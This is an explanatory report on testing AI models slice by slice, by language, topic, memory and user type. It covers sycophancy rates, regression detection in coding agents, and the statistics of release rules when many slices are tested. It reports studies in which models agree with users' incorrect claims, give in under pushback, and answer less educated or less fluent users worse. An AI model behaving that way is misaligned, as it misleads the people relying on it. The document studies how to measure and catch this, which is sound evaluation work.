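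Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of its replies, Claude Sonnet 4 in 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini in 73%. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of the user based on past conversations, raised these rates by about 45, 33 and 16 points. Adding the raw chat history instead raised them by only 2 to 12 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may partly explain its larger effect. Llama 4 Scout's rate, however, changed with the chat history but not significantly with the profile, and GPT-5.1's did not change significantly with either.

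*Recalling Too Well* (2026) likewise found more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, across three such systems and five models. The step that extracts memories from the conversations contributed substantially to the increase.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports a larger test with 14 models, 3,298 messages and synthetic users. The test counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised the rate by 7 points on average. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding conversation came between the user's profile and the message,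 the profile added only 3.9 points.

Memory can also make a single sycophantic lapse persist. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested 16 models in two frameworks for personal agents, which save notes for later use. Once the agent had saved a user's claim, it sided with the claim in 68.1% of runs. Saving the claim increased the rate in all 32 combinations of model and framework.

A developer who tests only on blank conversations will miss all of this. Memory is also an unusually easy slice to test, because the developer can compare results on the same prompts with and without a profile.

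### Who the user is

There is less evidence on whether models treat groups of people differently. Jain and colleagues found no significant association between sycophancy and the students' gender or political views, but 38 students are too few to rule out a moderate one.

The user's attitude had a much clearer effect. In the Meta study, the average rate of inappropriate agreement without a profile was 34% when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement and 14% when it showed a lot. Some of this gap may come from the grader, which took the user's openness into account when judging whether agreement was appropriate. But the result fits Anthropic's finding that Claude was more sycophantic when people pushed back.

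Claiming expertise seems to matter less. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and no model's rate varied by more than 4.4 points between users described as beginners, intermediate or advanced. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), however, reports that models defer more to a claim when the prompt attributes it to a more reliable source, and that they often side with such a source against the user.

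Research on users' education and fluency first measured accuracy. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. With no biography, Claude Opus answered 95.6% of science questions correctly. It answered 69.3% correctly for an Iranian user with little formal education, compared with 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the same comparison, and Llama 3 8B did better on TruthfulQA with most of these biographies than with none.

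Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. One user, Alexei, introduces himself in broken English as a fisherman from a small Russian village with little schooling, which real users rarely do before asking a chemistry question. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real English writing requests at different levels of fluency and found that 34 open models gave worse answers to the least fluent versions. They measured writing quality, so their results don't show whether current assistants are less honest with less fluent users.

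### Lasting differences and regressions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns differences in level: a model behaves worse in one slice than in another at a given time. A regression is measured against the current model instead. With r for a slice's rate and R for the average, as before, the two quantities are

level difference = r(candidate) − R(candidate)

regression = r(candidate) − r(current model)

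A gap between languages can occur without a regression between models, and vice versa. Suppose the sycophancy rate in Portuguese is 20% in both the current model and the candidate, while both models average 7.4% across languages. Portuguese speakers get a more sycophantic assistant than average, but the update did not make it worse. If the Portuguese rate instead rises from 4% to 9%, there is a regression, even though the rate is still close to the average.

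An absolute floor and a no-regression rule give different results in these cases. With a 10% limit for each slice, the developer would block the candidate that stays at 20%, although blocking it does nothing for Portuguese speakers. The developer would even block a candidate that lowered the rate from 20% to 14%, keeping the worse model in use. Only a no-regression rule with a small margin would block the candidate whose rate rises from 4% to 9%.

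The evidence for localized regressions in sycophancy is much weaker than the evidence for lasting differences. None of the three multilingual studies compared a model with its direct successor. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested models on requests for help in which students mention an answer, and found that GPT-4.1 was swayed more than the older GPT-4o, despite being more capable in general. But this was an overall change, which an aggregate floor could have caught.

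The strongest evidence that models can get worse on particular slices comes from other behaviors. Newer OpenAI models reliably did worse on some test questions, and bias training lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions about appearance. Keough's result on praise-seeking prompts suggests the same can happen with sycophancy, but it could be noise.

Differences between models give an indirect reason to expect such regressions. Qwen gave in most in English and Llama in Russian, so differences in training can evidently change the language in which a model is most likely to give in. An update also changes the training, though usually by less than the difference between two companies' models. Pokharel and Agrawal's test could show how often this happens, since it needs only 200 questions per language and could be run on each new version of a model alongside the old one.

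## How slices are chosen

A per-slice floor protects only the slices that someone has defined. A developer that sets a floor for each language would block a model that is far too agreeable in Portuguese, but might release one that is far too agreeable about marriages in every language.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the choices involved in designing tests that report results separately for different groups of people. These include the purpose of the test, who runs it, which groups it covers and where the data come from. The paper's running example is software that analyzes faces. Tests of chat assistants involve most of the same choices and some new ones, because a developer can divide conversations by content as well as by user.

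### Ways to divide conversations

A developer can slice by usage category, such as relationship advice or coding, using only the text of the conversations and a classifier to sort them. Anthropic's nine guidance topics are slices of this kind. But a conversation can start with a question about a work schedule and move on to one about a divorce, and a single label leaves out one of the two topics. Broad categories also combine very different requests. "Health", for example, covers both a sprained ankle and a plan to stop taking an antidepressant.

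Language is easier to label, since software can usually identify it from the text. Finding natural prompts and a reliable grader in each language is harder. Language slices miss dialects and people who mix languages, and they count a Lao speaker who writes in English as an English user. The developer also has to decide how finely to divide languages, since even close ones like Spanish and Portuguese can have very different rates.

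Slicing by severity separates conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm from those where it would only be annoying, so a developer can set a stricter limit for medication than for poetry. Someone has to define serious harm in writing and label each conversation, preferably from the user's message alone, so that the label doesn't depend on which model replied. But people often leave out the facts that make a question dangerous. Mild harm also adds up when it is common, and OpenAI's safety tests for high-stakes subjects did not catch the everyday flattery of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

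A developer can also slice by what happens during the conversation, such as the user pushing back. This requires conversations with several turns. It also lets the model's own replies affect which conversations end up in the slice, a problem the other divisions mostly avoid. If a candidate agrees with everything immediately, users have little to push back against, so its worst conversations never enter the slice and the rate there can fall while the model gets worse. To avoid this, the developer can give both models the same scripted challenge, as Pokharel and Agrawal did, or have both continue the same existing conversation, as Anthropic did in its stress test. But scripted challenges are cruder than what people actually write, and a model continuing an existing conversation has to follow earlier replies that it might never have given.

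### User attributes

Slicing by user is hardest because an assistant often doesn't know a person's age, gender or education. Barocas and colleagues distinguish social categories, such as race and gender, from observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. The closest equivalent in text is the distinction between being an immigrant and writing in broken English. A developer can measure fluency from the text alone, but a result about fluency is weak evidence about immigrants, many of whom write English well.

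A developer who wants to know a user's social category can ask the user, consult official records or infer it. Barocas and colleagues describe problems with all three. Self-reported information may not be available, and official records may list a gender the person doesn't identify with. Inference can be wrong, and it imposes a label on someone who never agreed to it. A dataset that records group membership can itself harm the people in it, and some people may not want such a test at all.

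Wrong inferences about who belongs in a slice can also hide the failure that the slice is meant to reveal. Suppose an assistant's sycophancy rate is 20% with teenagers and 6% with everyone else, and the developer uses a classifier to guess who is a teenager. If only a quarter of the users it labels as teenagers are teenagers, the measured rate for that slice is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 6% = 9.5%, which passes a 10% limit.

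Invented users, like those in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biographies, avoid the privacy problem, but real users may reveal who they are gradually or not at all.

Even with correct labels, a gap between groups may have a cause other than how the model treats them. Barocas and colleagues cite a US government test in which face recognition systems more often failed to match two photos of the same person if that person was Asian. The government's report noted that the time between photos might have differed between groups. Similarly, if Portuguese speakers ask more about relationships, their sycophancy rate may be higher even if the model treats both languages alike. A developer can check by giving the model the same prompts in both languages, as Shah and colleagues did. Portuguese speakers would get more sycophantic answers either way, but the developer needs to know the cause to choose the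 right training data.

### Slices fixed in advance and slices found by searching

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory tests, which check a hypothesis stated beforehand, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. They consider most well-known per-slice tests exploratory, because a confirmatory test has to account for everything else that could affect the result. A floor that can block a release needs something close to a confirmatory test, which is easiest to run on a few slices chosen in advance. Fixed slices also let a developer compare one release with the next and stop anyone from redrawing a slice after seeing a bad result.

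The drawback is that fixed slices catch only the failures that someone anticipated. As *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out, it is often hard to know beforehand which groups matter, and slices based on recorded information work only if someone recorded the right categories. Researchers have therefore developed methods that search the test results for weak slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group of examples whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin ε:

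error in the slice > overall error + ε

The group should also be as coherent as possible, so that a person can understand what its members have in common. Without that condition, the search would be trivial. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, note that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to exactly the people it misclassified. Similarly, "all conversations in which the model was sycophantic" is a useless slice with a sycophancy rate of 100%.

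A coherent slice can still look bad by chance. Suppose a developer divides 5,000 conversations into 100 slices of 50, and the true sycophancy rate is 9% in every slice. The worst slice will typically have about 10 sycophantic conversations, or 20%. If the developer tests that slice again on 50 new conversations, the expected number is 4.5, because its true rate is still 9%. A slice that really is worse than the others will also tend to look worse than it is, because the developer picked it partly due to random variation that raised its measured rate.

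This is why a slice found by searching needs a retest on fresh data before it can block a release. The developer can search one half of the conversations and use the other half for the retest, or collect new ones. Asking the model the same questions again isn't enough, because that shows only whether it reliably fails on those questions. To collect new conversations, the developer needs a description of the slice that someone can apply without knowing the results, such as "people asking about a relative's diagnosis". If the weakness appears again in the retest, the developer can add the slice to the fixed list for later releases.

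### How CASPER picks slices to retest

Searching can also save money after an update by showing a developer where to look first. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) describe a method of the same name for choosing which slices to retest. They tried it on a coding agent, a language model that uses software tools to fix bugs. The test set was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues from 12 open-source projects.

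To use CASPER, the developer first runs the old version of the agent on all 500 issues and records whether each fix passed its tests. CASPER then uses the logs to calculate ten measures of how the agent worked, such as the share of its turns spent on testing and how often it returned to the same file.

It then forms slices by evolutionary search. The search starts with many random groupings of the 500 issues, repeatedly mixes and alters them, and keeps those that do best on three goals. Issues in a slice should have the same outcome, either mostly fixed or mostly failed, the agent should have worked on them in similar ways, and different slices should be far apart on the ten measures. The search produced 52 to 60 slices, each with 5 to 19 issues.

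After an update, the developer runs the new version on only one to four issues from each slice. A classifier trained on other updates uses the change in the failure rate, and the share of the slice that was run, to predict whether the slice got worse, got better or stayed the same. CASPER lists the slices predicted to have gotten worse first. Within each group, it ranks slices by how much the agent's way of working changed, using a second model that predicts failure from the ten measures.

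Muse and colleagues tested four changes. To determine which slices had really regressed, they compared both versions on all 500 issues:

| Change | Issues fixed before | Issues fixed after | Slices that regressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
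| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four cases, the agent improved overall while several slices got worse. But Muse and colleagues counted any increase in failures as a regression, even one more failure in a slice of five.

CASPER makes such regressions more likely because it groups issues that the old version fixed, and a slice in which every issue was fixed can only get worse. Suppose an agent fixes each of five issues 80% of the time and happens to fix all five in the first run. If the same agent runs again, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the slice would then count as regressed even though the agent had not changed. Muse and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This reduces the problem but may not remove it. A second run of the old version would show how many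 of the regressions were noise.

Muse and colleagues scored the ranking by how quickly a developer working down the list would find the regressed slices. The score is the area under a curve that plots the share of regressed slices found against the share of the list inspected. With four issues per slice, CASPER scored 0.58 to 0.61, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for a random order. With one issue per slice, it scored 0.47 to 0.54. Running four issues from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs instead of 500, a moderate reduction.

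These scores are probably somewhat optimistic because Muse and colleagues tried twelve variants of the ranking and reported the best one for each change, again picking a result because it looked good. The choice of variant mattered most for the switch from Sonnet to Opus, the closest of the four changes to an ordinary model update. With three issues per slice, the worst variant scored 0.37 there, below the 0.41 of a random order. The reported uniformity of the slices has the same weakness, because it was measured on the runs that CASPER used to form them. On average, 97% to 98% of the issues in a slice had the same outcome, compared with 74% to 84% for standard clustering methods.

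Nobody has shown that the method works for sycophancy. A developer would have to replace the ten measures with ones suited to conversation, such as how often the model reverses itself after a challenge. CASPER's slices are also lists of particular test cases, without a description that would let someone collect new ones, so they are much less useful for setting per-slice floors than for deciding what to rerun.

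### Combinations of slices

Suppose a developer has a 10% limit for each topic and each language, and the conversations are spread equally over four combinations. Here is an invented set of sycophancy rates:

| | English | Portuguese | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| Career advice | 16% | 2% | 9% |
| Both topics | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Each topic and each language averages 9%, so the model meets every floor. But it fails badly with Portuguese speakers asking about relationships and with English speakers asking about careers.

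Kearns and colleagues call the equivalent problem in fairness research "fairness gerrymandering". In their example, a classifier gives a positive result only to black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, half of each sex and half of each race get a positive result, but black women never do. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which reviews later work, reports that common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfy the fairness constraint for each attribute but substantially violate it for combinations of attributes.

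Barocas and colleagues cite the Gender Shades study of three commercial systems that classify gender from a photo. All three made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women or darker-skinned people overall. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing face dataset and 4.4% of another, so the researchers built their own from photos of members of six national parliaments.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Shah and colleagues studied 38 languages and 33 topics, which make 1,254 cells. They could fill every cell because they used machine translation and didn't have to grade written replies. If Anthropic's 37,657 guidance conversations were spread evenly over that many cells, each would get about 30, and real traffic would leave many of them empty. Adding two yes-or-no divisions, such as whether the user pushed back and whether the assistant had stored memories,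 would bring the total to 5,016 cells, and some of those would fail by chance alone.

A developer also can't count on an efficient method that always finds the worst combination. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a classifier for unfairness across a rich family of subgroups is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case. The proof also suggests a practical approach, because ordinary learning methods often do well on such problems. A developer could train a simple model to predict from language, topic and other labels which conversations will be sycophantic, and then test the combinations it flags on new conversations.

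Earlier results can also show which combinations should have their own floor. Shah and colleagues' results give little reason to set separate floors for combinations of language and topic severity, but Paraschou and colleagues found a decline that was visible only in a combination.

### Minimum sizes in US school accountability

A developer who can't test every slice properly may set a minimum size and ignore smaller slices. US schools tried this on a large scale under the No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002. The law in effect set per-slice floors. In each school, a set share of students had to be proficient in reading and mathematics, overall and in each of several subgroups: major racial and ethnic groups, low-income students, students with disabilities and students with limited English. If one subgroup missed the target, the whole school did, and schools that received certain federal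 funds faced increasingly serious consequences after two years of missing it.

A subgroup counted only if it met a minimum size, which each state chose subject to federal approval. In 2006 the minimums ranged from 5 to 75 students, according to Education Week (2006). Louisiana counted a subgroup of 10, while California required either 100 students or 50 who made up at least 15% of those tested. States had legitimate reasons for a minimum, since results for a few students are noisy and can reveal how an individual did. But the law treated a subgroup below the minimum as having met its target.

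The Associated Press estimated in 2006 that schools were not held accountable for the scores of about 1.9 million students when results were broken down by race or ethnicity. *Analysis Finds Minority NCLB Scores Widely Excluded* (Olson and Jacobson, 2006) reports that the No Child Left Behind rules left out fewer than 2% of white students, roughly 10% of black and Hispanic students, more than a third of Asian students and nearly half of American Indian students. State officials replied that these students still counted in the school's overall result, and often in another subgroup or at the district level. The Associated Press's note on its method, which Fox News carried, adds that nearly two dozen states had won approval to exclude more scores.

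Raising the minimum subgroup size made it much easier for schools to pass. Simpson, Gong and Marion (2006), in *Effect of Minimum Cell Sizes and Confidence Interval Sizes for Special Education*, applied different minimums to test data from five states, looking only at whole schools and their special-education students. In one state, raising the minimum from 10 to 60 students increased the share of schools that passed from 19% to 70%, and the share of special-education students left out of the subgroup results from 1.5% to 67.5%. In two other states, a minimum of 60 left out about 99% of special-education students. Requiring stronger statistical evidence before failing a school had a much smaller effect on pass rates.

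The Department of Education later required states to justify their minimums and report how many students they excluded, but it didn't impose a single number (Federal Register, 2008). Commenters had proposed minimums from 10 to 67, and the department found neither a consensus nor research to support any particular one. All4Ed's *N Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018) lists the minimums under the later Every Student Succeeds Act. Many states chose 20, while California and New York were among those that chose 30. Some states set a lower minimum for publishing results than for judging schools. Illinois, for example, used 10 for publishing and 20 for judging. A developer could do the same by publishing rates for slices that are too small to block a release.

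### What subgroup rules did to schools

Kane and Staiger studied similar rules that California and Texas already had in *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems* (2002). California gave money to schools if their overall scores rose enough and every large enough subgroup also met its target. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, 82% of those with a single subgroup won an award, compared with 47% of those with four or more. The more diverse schools had improved slightly more overall, but they won fewer awards because each additional subgroup was another chance to miss a target, and scores for small groups vary a lot from year to year.

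The minimum group size also affected results. In Texas, a group generally counted once it made up 10% of a school's students. Among schools where 9% of students were Latino, 42% earned the top rating, compared with fewer than 20% of schools where 10% were Latino. Such a cutoff gives schools a reason to reclassify students or keep some home on test day. Kane and Staiger found a suspicious cluster of Texas schools just below the cutoff for African American students, but found none for Latino students or in California.

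They also found no sign that the rules helped the students they were meant to protect. Black and Latino students in California scored no higher in schools just above the cutoff than in schools just below it, and the same was true of Latino students in Texas. Kane and Staiger concluded that subgroup targets were counterproductive. They suggested that teachers may find it hard to direct their efforts at one group.

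This last finding may not carry over to AI models, because a developer can direct training at one slice, as Anthropic did with relationship guidance. A school also can't enroll more students to get a better estimate, but a developer can write more test prompts for a rare slice, so it has less reason to set a minimum based on traffic.

Developers have the same incentive to choose convenient slices that states had, and more freedom to do so, since no law lists the subgroups. Suppose legal advice makes up 5% of traffic and has a sycophancy rate of 20%, while career advice makes up 30% and has a rate of 8%. Combined into one slice called "professional advice", they have a rate of (5 × 20% + 30 × 8%) / 35 = 9.7%, which is within a 10% limit. This can happen without bad faith, because "professional advice" is a sensible category. Critics of the company have the opposite incentive, and with enough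 ways to divide the data they can nearly always find a slice that fails. Barocas and colleagues note that outside evaluators may be more credible, but usually see only a system's outputs and may have fewer resources.

The developer can best protect against both by publishing the list of slices and any minimum size before testing the candidate. The rule should also treat a slice below the minimum as untested, whereas No Child Left Behind would have treated it as passing. The developer then has to collect more conversations, estimate the slice's rate using data from the other slices, or state openly that it is releasing the model without knowing that rate.

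## False alarms and missed failures when many slices are tested

Even with a published list of slices and a limit for each, a developer has to decide what to do when a slice's result is unclear. With a 10% limit on sycophancy and 200 test conversations per slice, a slice that meets the limit would produce 28 or more sycophantic conversations less than 5% of the time, so a count that high is good evidence that the slice fails. A count of 12 or fewer is good evidence that it passes, because a slice above the limit would produce so few less than 5% of the time. A count from 13 to 27 leaves it unclear whether the slice meets the limit.

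The developer can handle the unclear cases in two ways:

- Rule A: block the release if the data show that any slice fails.
- Rule B: release only if the data show that every slice passes.

A slice with 20 sycophantic conversations gets through under Rule A but stops the release under Rule B. Rule A treats every slice as sound until the data show otherwise, and Rule B puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Statisticians call it a type I error to reject a starting assumption that is true, and a type II error to keep one that is false. Because the two rules start from opposite assumptions, the terms swap meanings:

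| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Every slice passes | At least one slice fails |
| Type I error | False block | False pass |
| Type II error | False pass | False block |

### Rule A: block if any slice fails

Under Rule A, one false alarm is enough to block a release. If each of k independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

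This comes to 37% with nine slices, the number of topics in Anthropic's guidance study, and 86% with 38, the number of languages that Shah and colleagues tested.

For an absolute floor, these figures are a worst case, because a slice has the full 5% chance of a false alarm only if its true rate is exactly at the limit. A candidate with a rate of 8% in all nine slices would be falsely blocked only about 2% of the time. The figures are much more accurate for a no-regression rule with no margin. If an update changes nothing, the true change in every slice is zero, which is exactly that rule's limit, so each test has the full 5% chance of a false alarm.

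The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with nine slices each test gets 5% / 9, or about 0.56%. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% whether or not the slices are independent.

Correcting for multiple slices also means the developer needs stronger evidence to fail any one of them. With 200 conversations per slice, the number of sycophantic conversations needed to show a failure rises from 28 to 32 when correcting for nine slices, and to 35 for 38 slices. A slice with a true sycophancy rate of 16% would reach 28 about 81% of the time, 32 about 53% of the time, and 35 about 31% of the time. If no other slice raises an alarm, correcting for nine slices increases the chance of releasing this candidate from 19% to 47%. More data can restore the lost sensitivity. *Resolution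 Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by about 2.1.

The Holm procedure is a less strict correction. The developer calculates each slice's p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the slice were exactly at the limit. The developer then compares the smallest p-value with 5% / 9, the next with 5% / 8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Holm can identify more failing slices than Bonferroni, which helps a developer decide what to repair. But it never changes the decision under Rule A, because one failing slice blocks the release and both methods compare the smallest p-value with the same threshold. The gain can be small even for finding individual differences. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a power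 of 21.0% with Bonferroni and 21.9% with Holm in simulated evaluations with pass/fail scores.

Rule A also rewards a developer for testing less. With 20 conversations instead of 200, the chance of catching the slice with a 16% rate would drop from 81% to about 21%, even without a correction. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives a starker example. An update lowers a slice's score by 20 points, the developer tolerates a drop of 5 points, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. A developer using Rule A would release this update 56% of the time, and one using Rule B would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

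### Rule B: release only if every slice passes

Rule B needs no correction to limit false passes. Suppose one of nine slices truly fails. The developer releases the candidate only if all nine slices pass their tests, including the failing one, and the failing one has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance of a release therefore can't be higher than 5%, however many other slices there are:

P(false pass) ≤ P(the failing slice passes its test) ≤ 5%

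Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) credits to a 1982 paper by Berger. The argument doesn't require independent slices. The actual false-pass rate is often well below 5%, because a candidate with several failing slices has to pass all of them by chance. It comes close to 5% when one slice is just above the limit and the others pass easily.

Rule B produces many false blocks. A slice with a true sycophancy rate of 5% and 200 test conversations has about an 80% chance of passing, which requires 12 or fewer sycophantic conversations. If all nine slices are like this and independent, the chance that they all pass is 0.8⁹, or 13%. The developer would therefore have an 87% chance of blocking a candidate with half the permitted rate of sycophancy. The candidate with 8% in every slice, which Rule A would nearly always release, would have practically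 no chance under Rule B, since each of its slices would pass only about 18% of the time.

Drug regulators face the same problem when a treatment has to work on several outcomes at once. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) notes that a trial with 80% power on each of two independent outcomes has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. The agency rejects suggestions to make up for this by testing each outcome at an error rate of 6% or 7% instead of 5%, because that would weaken the evidence for each outcome. The same objection applies to slices. A looser test would more often pass a candidate that fails only in Portuguese, even though it would still almost never pass one that fails everywhere.

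Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation with 32 slices and 512 examples per slice. In one slice, the candidate was slightly worse than the developer's tolerance allowed. Rule A with a Bonferroni correction released it in 99.7% of trials, and Rule B in 2.6%. With a single slice, Rule A released it in 92.7% of trials, so adding slices and correcting for them made a harmful release more likely. The true loss was only 10% above the tolerance (0.022 against 0.020), and few tests with 512 examples per slice could have detected that, which makes the 99.7% less alarming.

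In the paper's small experiment on recognizing handwritten digits, Rule B kept the old model in every run, even when the new model had better average accuracy, because the tests had too little data to show that each slice was safe.

### How Spotify combines the rules

The music-streaming company Spotify uses both rules when it decides whether to ship a change to its product. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how it treats different measurements:

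| Measurements | Condition for shipping | Error that grows with their number | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success metrics | At least one improves | False pass | Divide the error rate by the number of success metrics |
| Guardrail metrics | All hold up within a set margin | False block | Give each test more power |
| Deterioration and quality tests | None detects a problem | False block | Divide the error rate by the number of these tests |

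For example, an experiment might aim to increase the minutes of music people play, with podcast minutes as a guardrail. Spotify also runs deterioration tests on its success and guardrail metrics, so one metric can have several roles. The guardrail tests follow Rule B, and the deterioration tests follow Rule A.

For the shipping decision as a whole, Schultzberg and colleagues call a false pass a type I error and a false block a type II error. Their proof for the guardrails has two parts. False passes need no adjustment, for the reason already given for Rule B. A false block happens when at least one sound guardrail fails its test, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

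P(false block) ≤ β₁ + β₂ + … + βₖ

β is the chance that a sound guardrail fails its test. With nine guardrails and no success metrics, keeping the sum of the βs to 20% means each can be at most 20% / 9, or 2.2%, so each test needs a power of at least 97.8%. If the rule also requires a success metric to improve, that adds another way to fail, so the developer divides the 20% by ten instead of nine.

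Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the full rule with five success metrics, five guardrails and four additional tests, aiming to ship a good change at least 80% of the time. With independent metrics and no adjustments, they shipped it only 26% of the time. Dividing the error rates in the usual way raised this to 32%, because the deterioration tests produced fewer false alarms. Also giving the guardrail and success tests more power raised it to 86%.

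In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026), Schultzberg applied different corrections to 1,296 past Spotify experiments, which contained 1,840 comparisons between a changed and an unchanged product. He corrected only the success metrics and left the guardrails at their ordinary error rate. The choice of correction had a clear effect on how often a change would ship:

| Correction for success metrics | Share of comparisons that ship |
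|---|---|
| None | 32.3% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 28.0% |
| Holm | 27.7% |
| Bonferroni | 23.1% |

(The Benjamini-Hochberg method, explained below, limits the share of false findings.) The table doesn't show which correction makes the best decisions, because nobody knows which changes were good. The gap between Holm and Bonferroni is also puzzling. One significant success metric is enough to ship, and both methods apply the same threshold to the smallest p-value, so they should nearly always agree. Schultzberg attributes the gap to effects that differ between metrics, but such differences would not change the threshold.

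The results give a developer good reason not to correct the tests under Rule B. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, dividing 5% by all twelve would leave 0.4% for each test, while dividing by only the two success metrics leaves 2.5%. Applying the 0.4% level to the guardrails as well would make sound candidates fail even more often, even though the false-pass rate was already under control.

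Product metrics differ from slices, however, and one of Schultzberg's arguments about them does not hold for a behavioral floor. Schultzberg argues that wrongly passing a guardrail does no harm if a success metric truly improved, because shipping the change was then correct. But an update that improves mathematics and raises sycophancy in Portuguese above the limit is a false pass, however large the improvement. The case for leaving Rule B uncorrected doesn't depend on Schultzberg's argument, because the 5% bound holds for any candidate with a failing slice.

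An experiment at Spotify also has one sample size for all its metrics, so adding a guardrail takes no data away from the others. But when a developer divides a fixed set of conversations into more slices, each slice has fewer conversations and less power. Finally, software can count minutes played, while a grader has to judge whether a reply is sycophantic. If the grader is too lenient in Lao, the Lao slice may pass every time, whichever correction for multiple tests the developer uses.

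### Correlated slices

The figures of 37% for Rule A and 13% for Rule B assume that a lucky result in one slice doesn't make a lucky result in another more likely. This assumption fails if the developer translates the same prompts into every language, because an unusually easy set of prompts improves the results in every language. It also fails when slices overlap, as when one conversation counts toward both the Portuguese slice and the relationships slice.

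Correlation between slices reduces false blocks under both rules. If nine slices always pass or fail together, Rule A's false-block rate falls from 37% to 5%, and the chance of release under Rule B rises from 13% to 80%. In simulations by Schultzberg and colleagues, five guardrails, each with about 80% power, all passed 33% of the time when independent and 77% when almost perfectly correlated.

The Bonferroni correction is needlessly strict in this situation. With nine perfectly correlated slices, it would lower the false-block rate to 0.56% even though the developer was willing to accept 5%. The FDA describes resampling methods that use the correlation in the data to recover some of the lost power, but their assumptions are hard to check in small samples. Rule B's limit on false passes holds whether or not the slices are correlated. Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the randomness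 their 32 slices shared, and the rate of harmful releases stayed below 5% throughout.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

After a release, a developer may monitor hundreds of slices to decide which ones to investigate. A few false alarms are acceptable here, as long as most alarms are real. The false discovery rate measures this. It is the expected share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero if there are no alarms:

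FDR = E[false alarms / all alarms]

The Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, at or below a chosen level α. The developer sorts the p-values of m slices from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most k × α / m, and flags every slice up to that rank. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 slices with α at 10% and gets 20 alarms. About two of these might be false, and checking them would take little time. Testing every slice at 5% without a correction could produce around 50 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction at 5% would flag only slices with p-values below 0.00005 and would miss many real problems.

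Some control over false alarms is most needed when a language model both proposes the patterns and looks for evidence of them. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested several such methods at Google DeepMind and found false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%. Adding a statistical filter lowered the rates to around the 10% target, but the methods then made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. The same filter could help a developer who searches for weak slices before retesting them.

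A release is a single decision, so the share of false alarms matters less than whether any slice fails. If every slice is sound, any alarm is false, and limiting the false discovery rate to 5% also limits the chance of a false block under Rule A to 5%. It does not limit false passes. The method is riskier for a developer who tests each language for a pass and launches only in those that pass. A false discovery is then a failing language that the developer has approved, and a 5% rate would allow this for one approved language in twenty on average. Schultzberg similarly argues that a few false leads matter little in a genetic study with thousands of tests, but each wrong decision to ship a product does its own harm.

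### Testing slices in a fixed order

A developer can also avoid a correction by testing in an order chosen beforehand. In the fixed-sequence method that the FDA describes, each test uses the full 5% error rate, and testing stops at the first result that isn't significant. In the FDA's example, the p-value is 0.59 for the first outcome and 0.001 for the second. The second result doesn't count, although a Bonferroni correction would have accepted it.

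This suits a launch that proceeds one language at a time. The developer might start with English, continue to Spanish only if English passes its test, then to Portuguese, and so on. The developer can launch in a failing language only after wrongly passing the earliest failing language on the list, which happens at most 5% of the time. But if English fails its test by bad luck, no other language gets the update.

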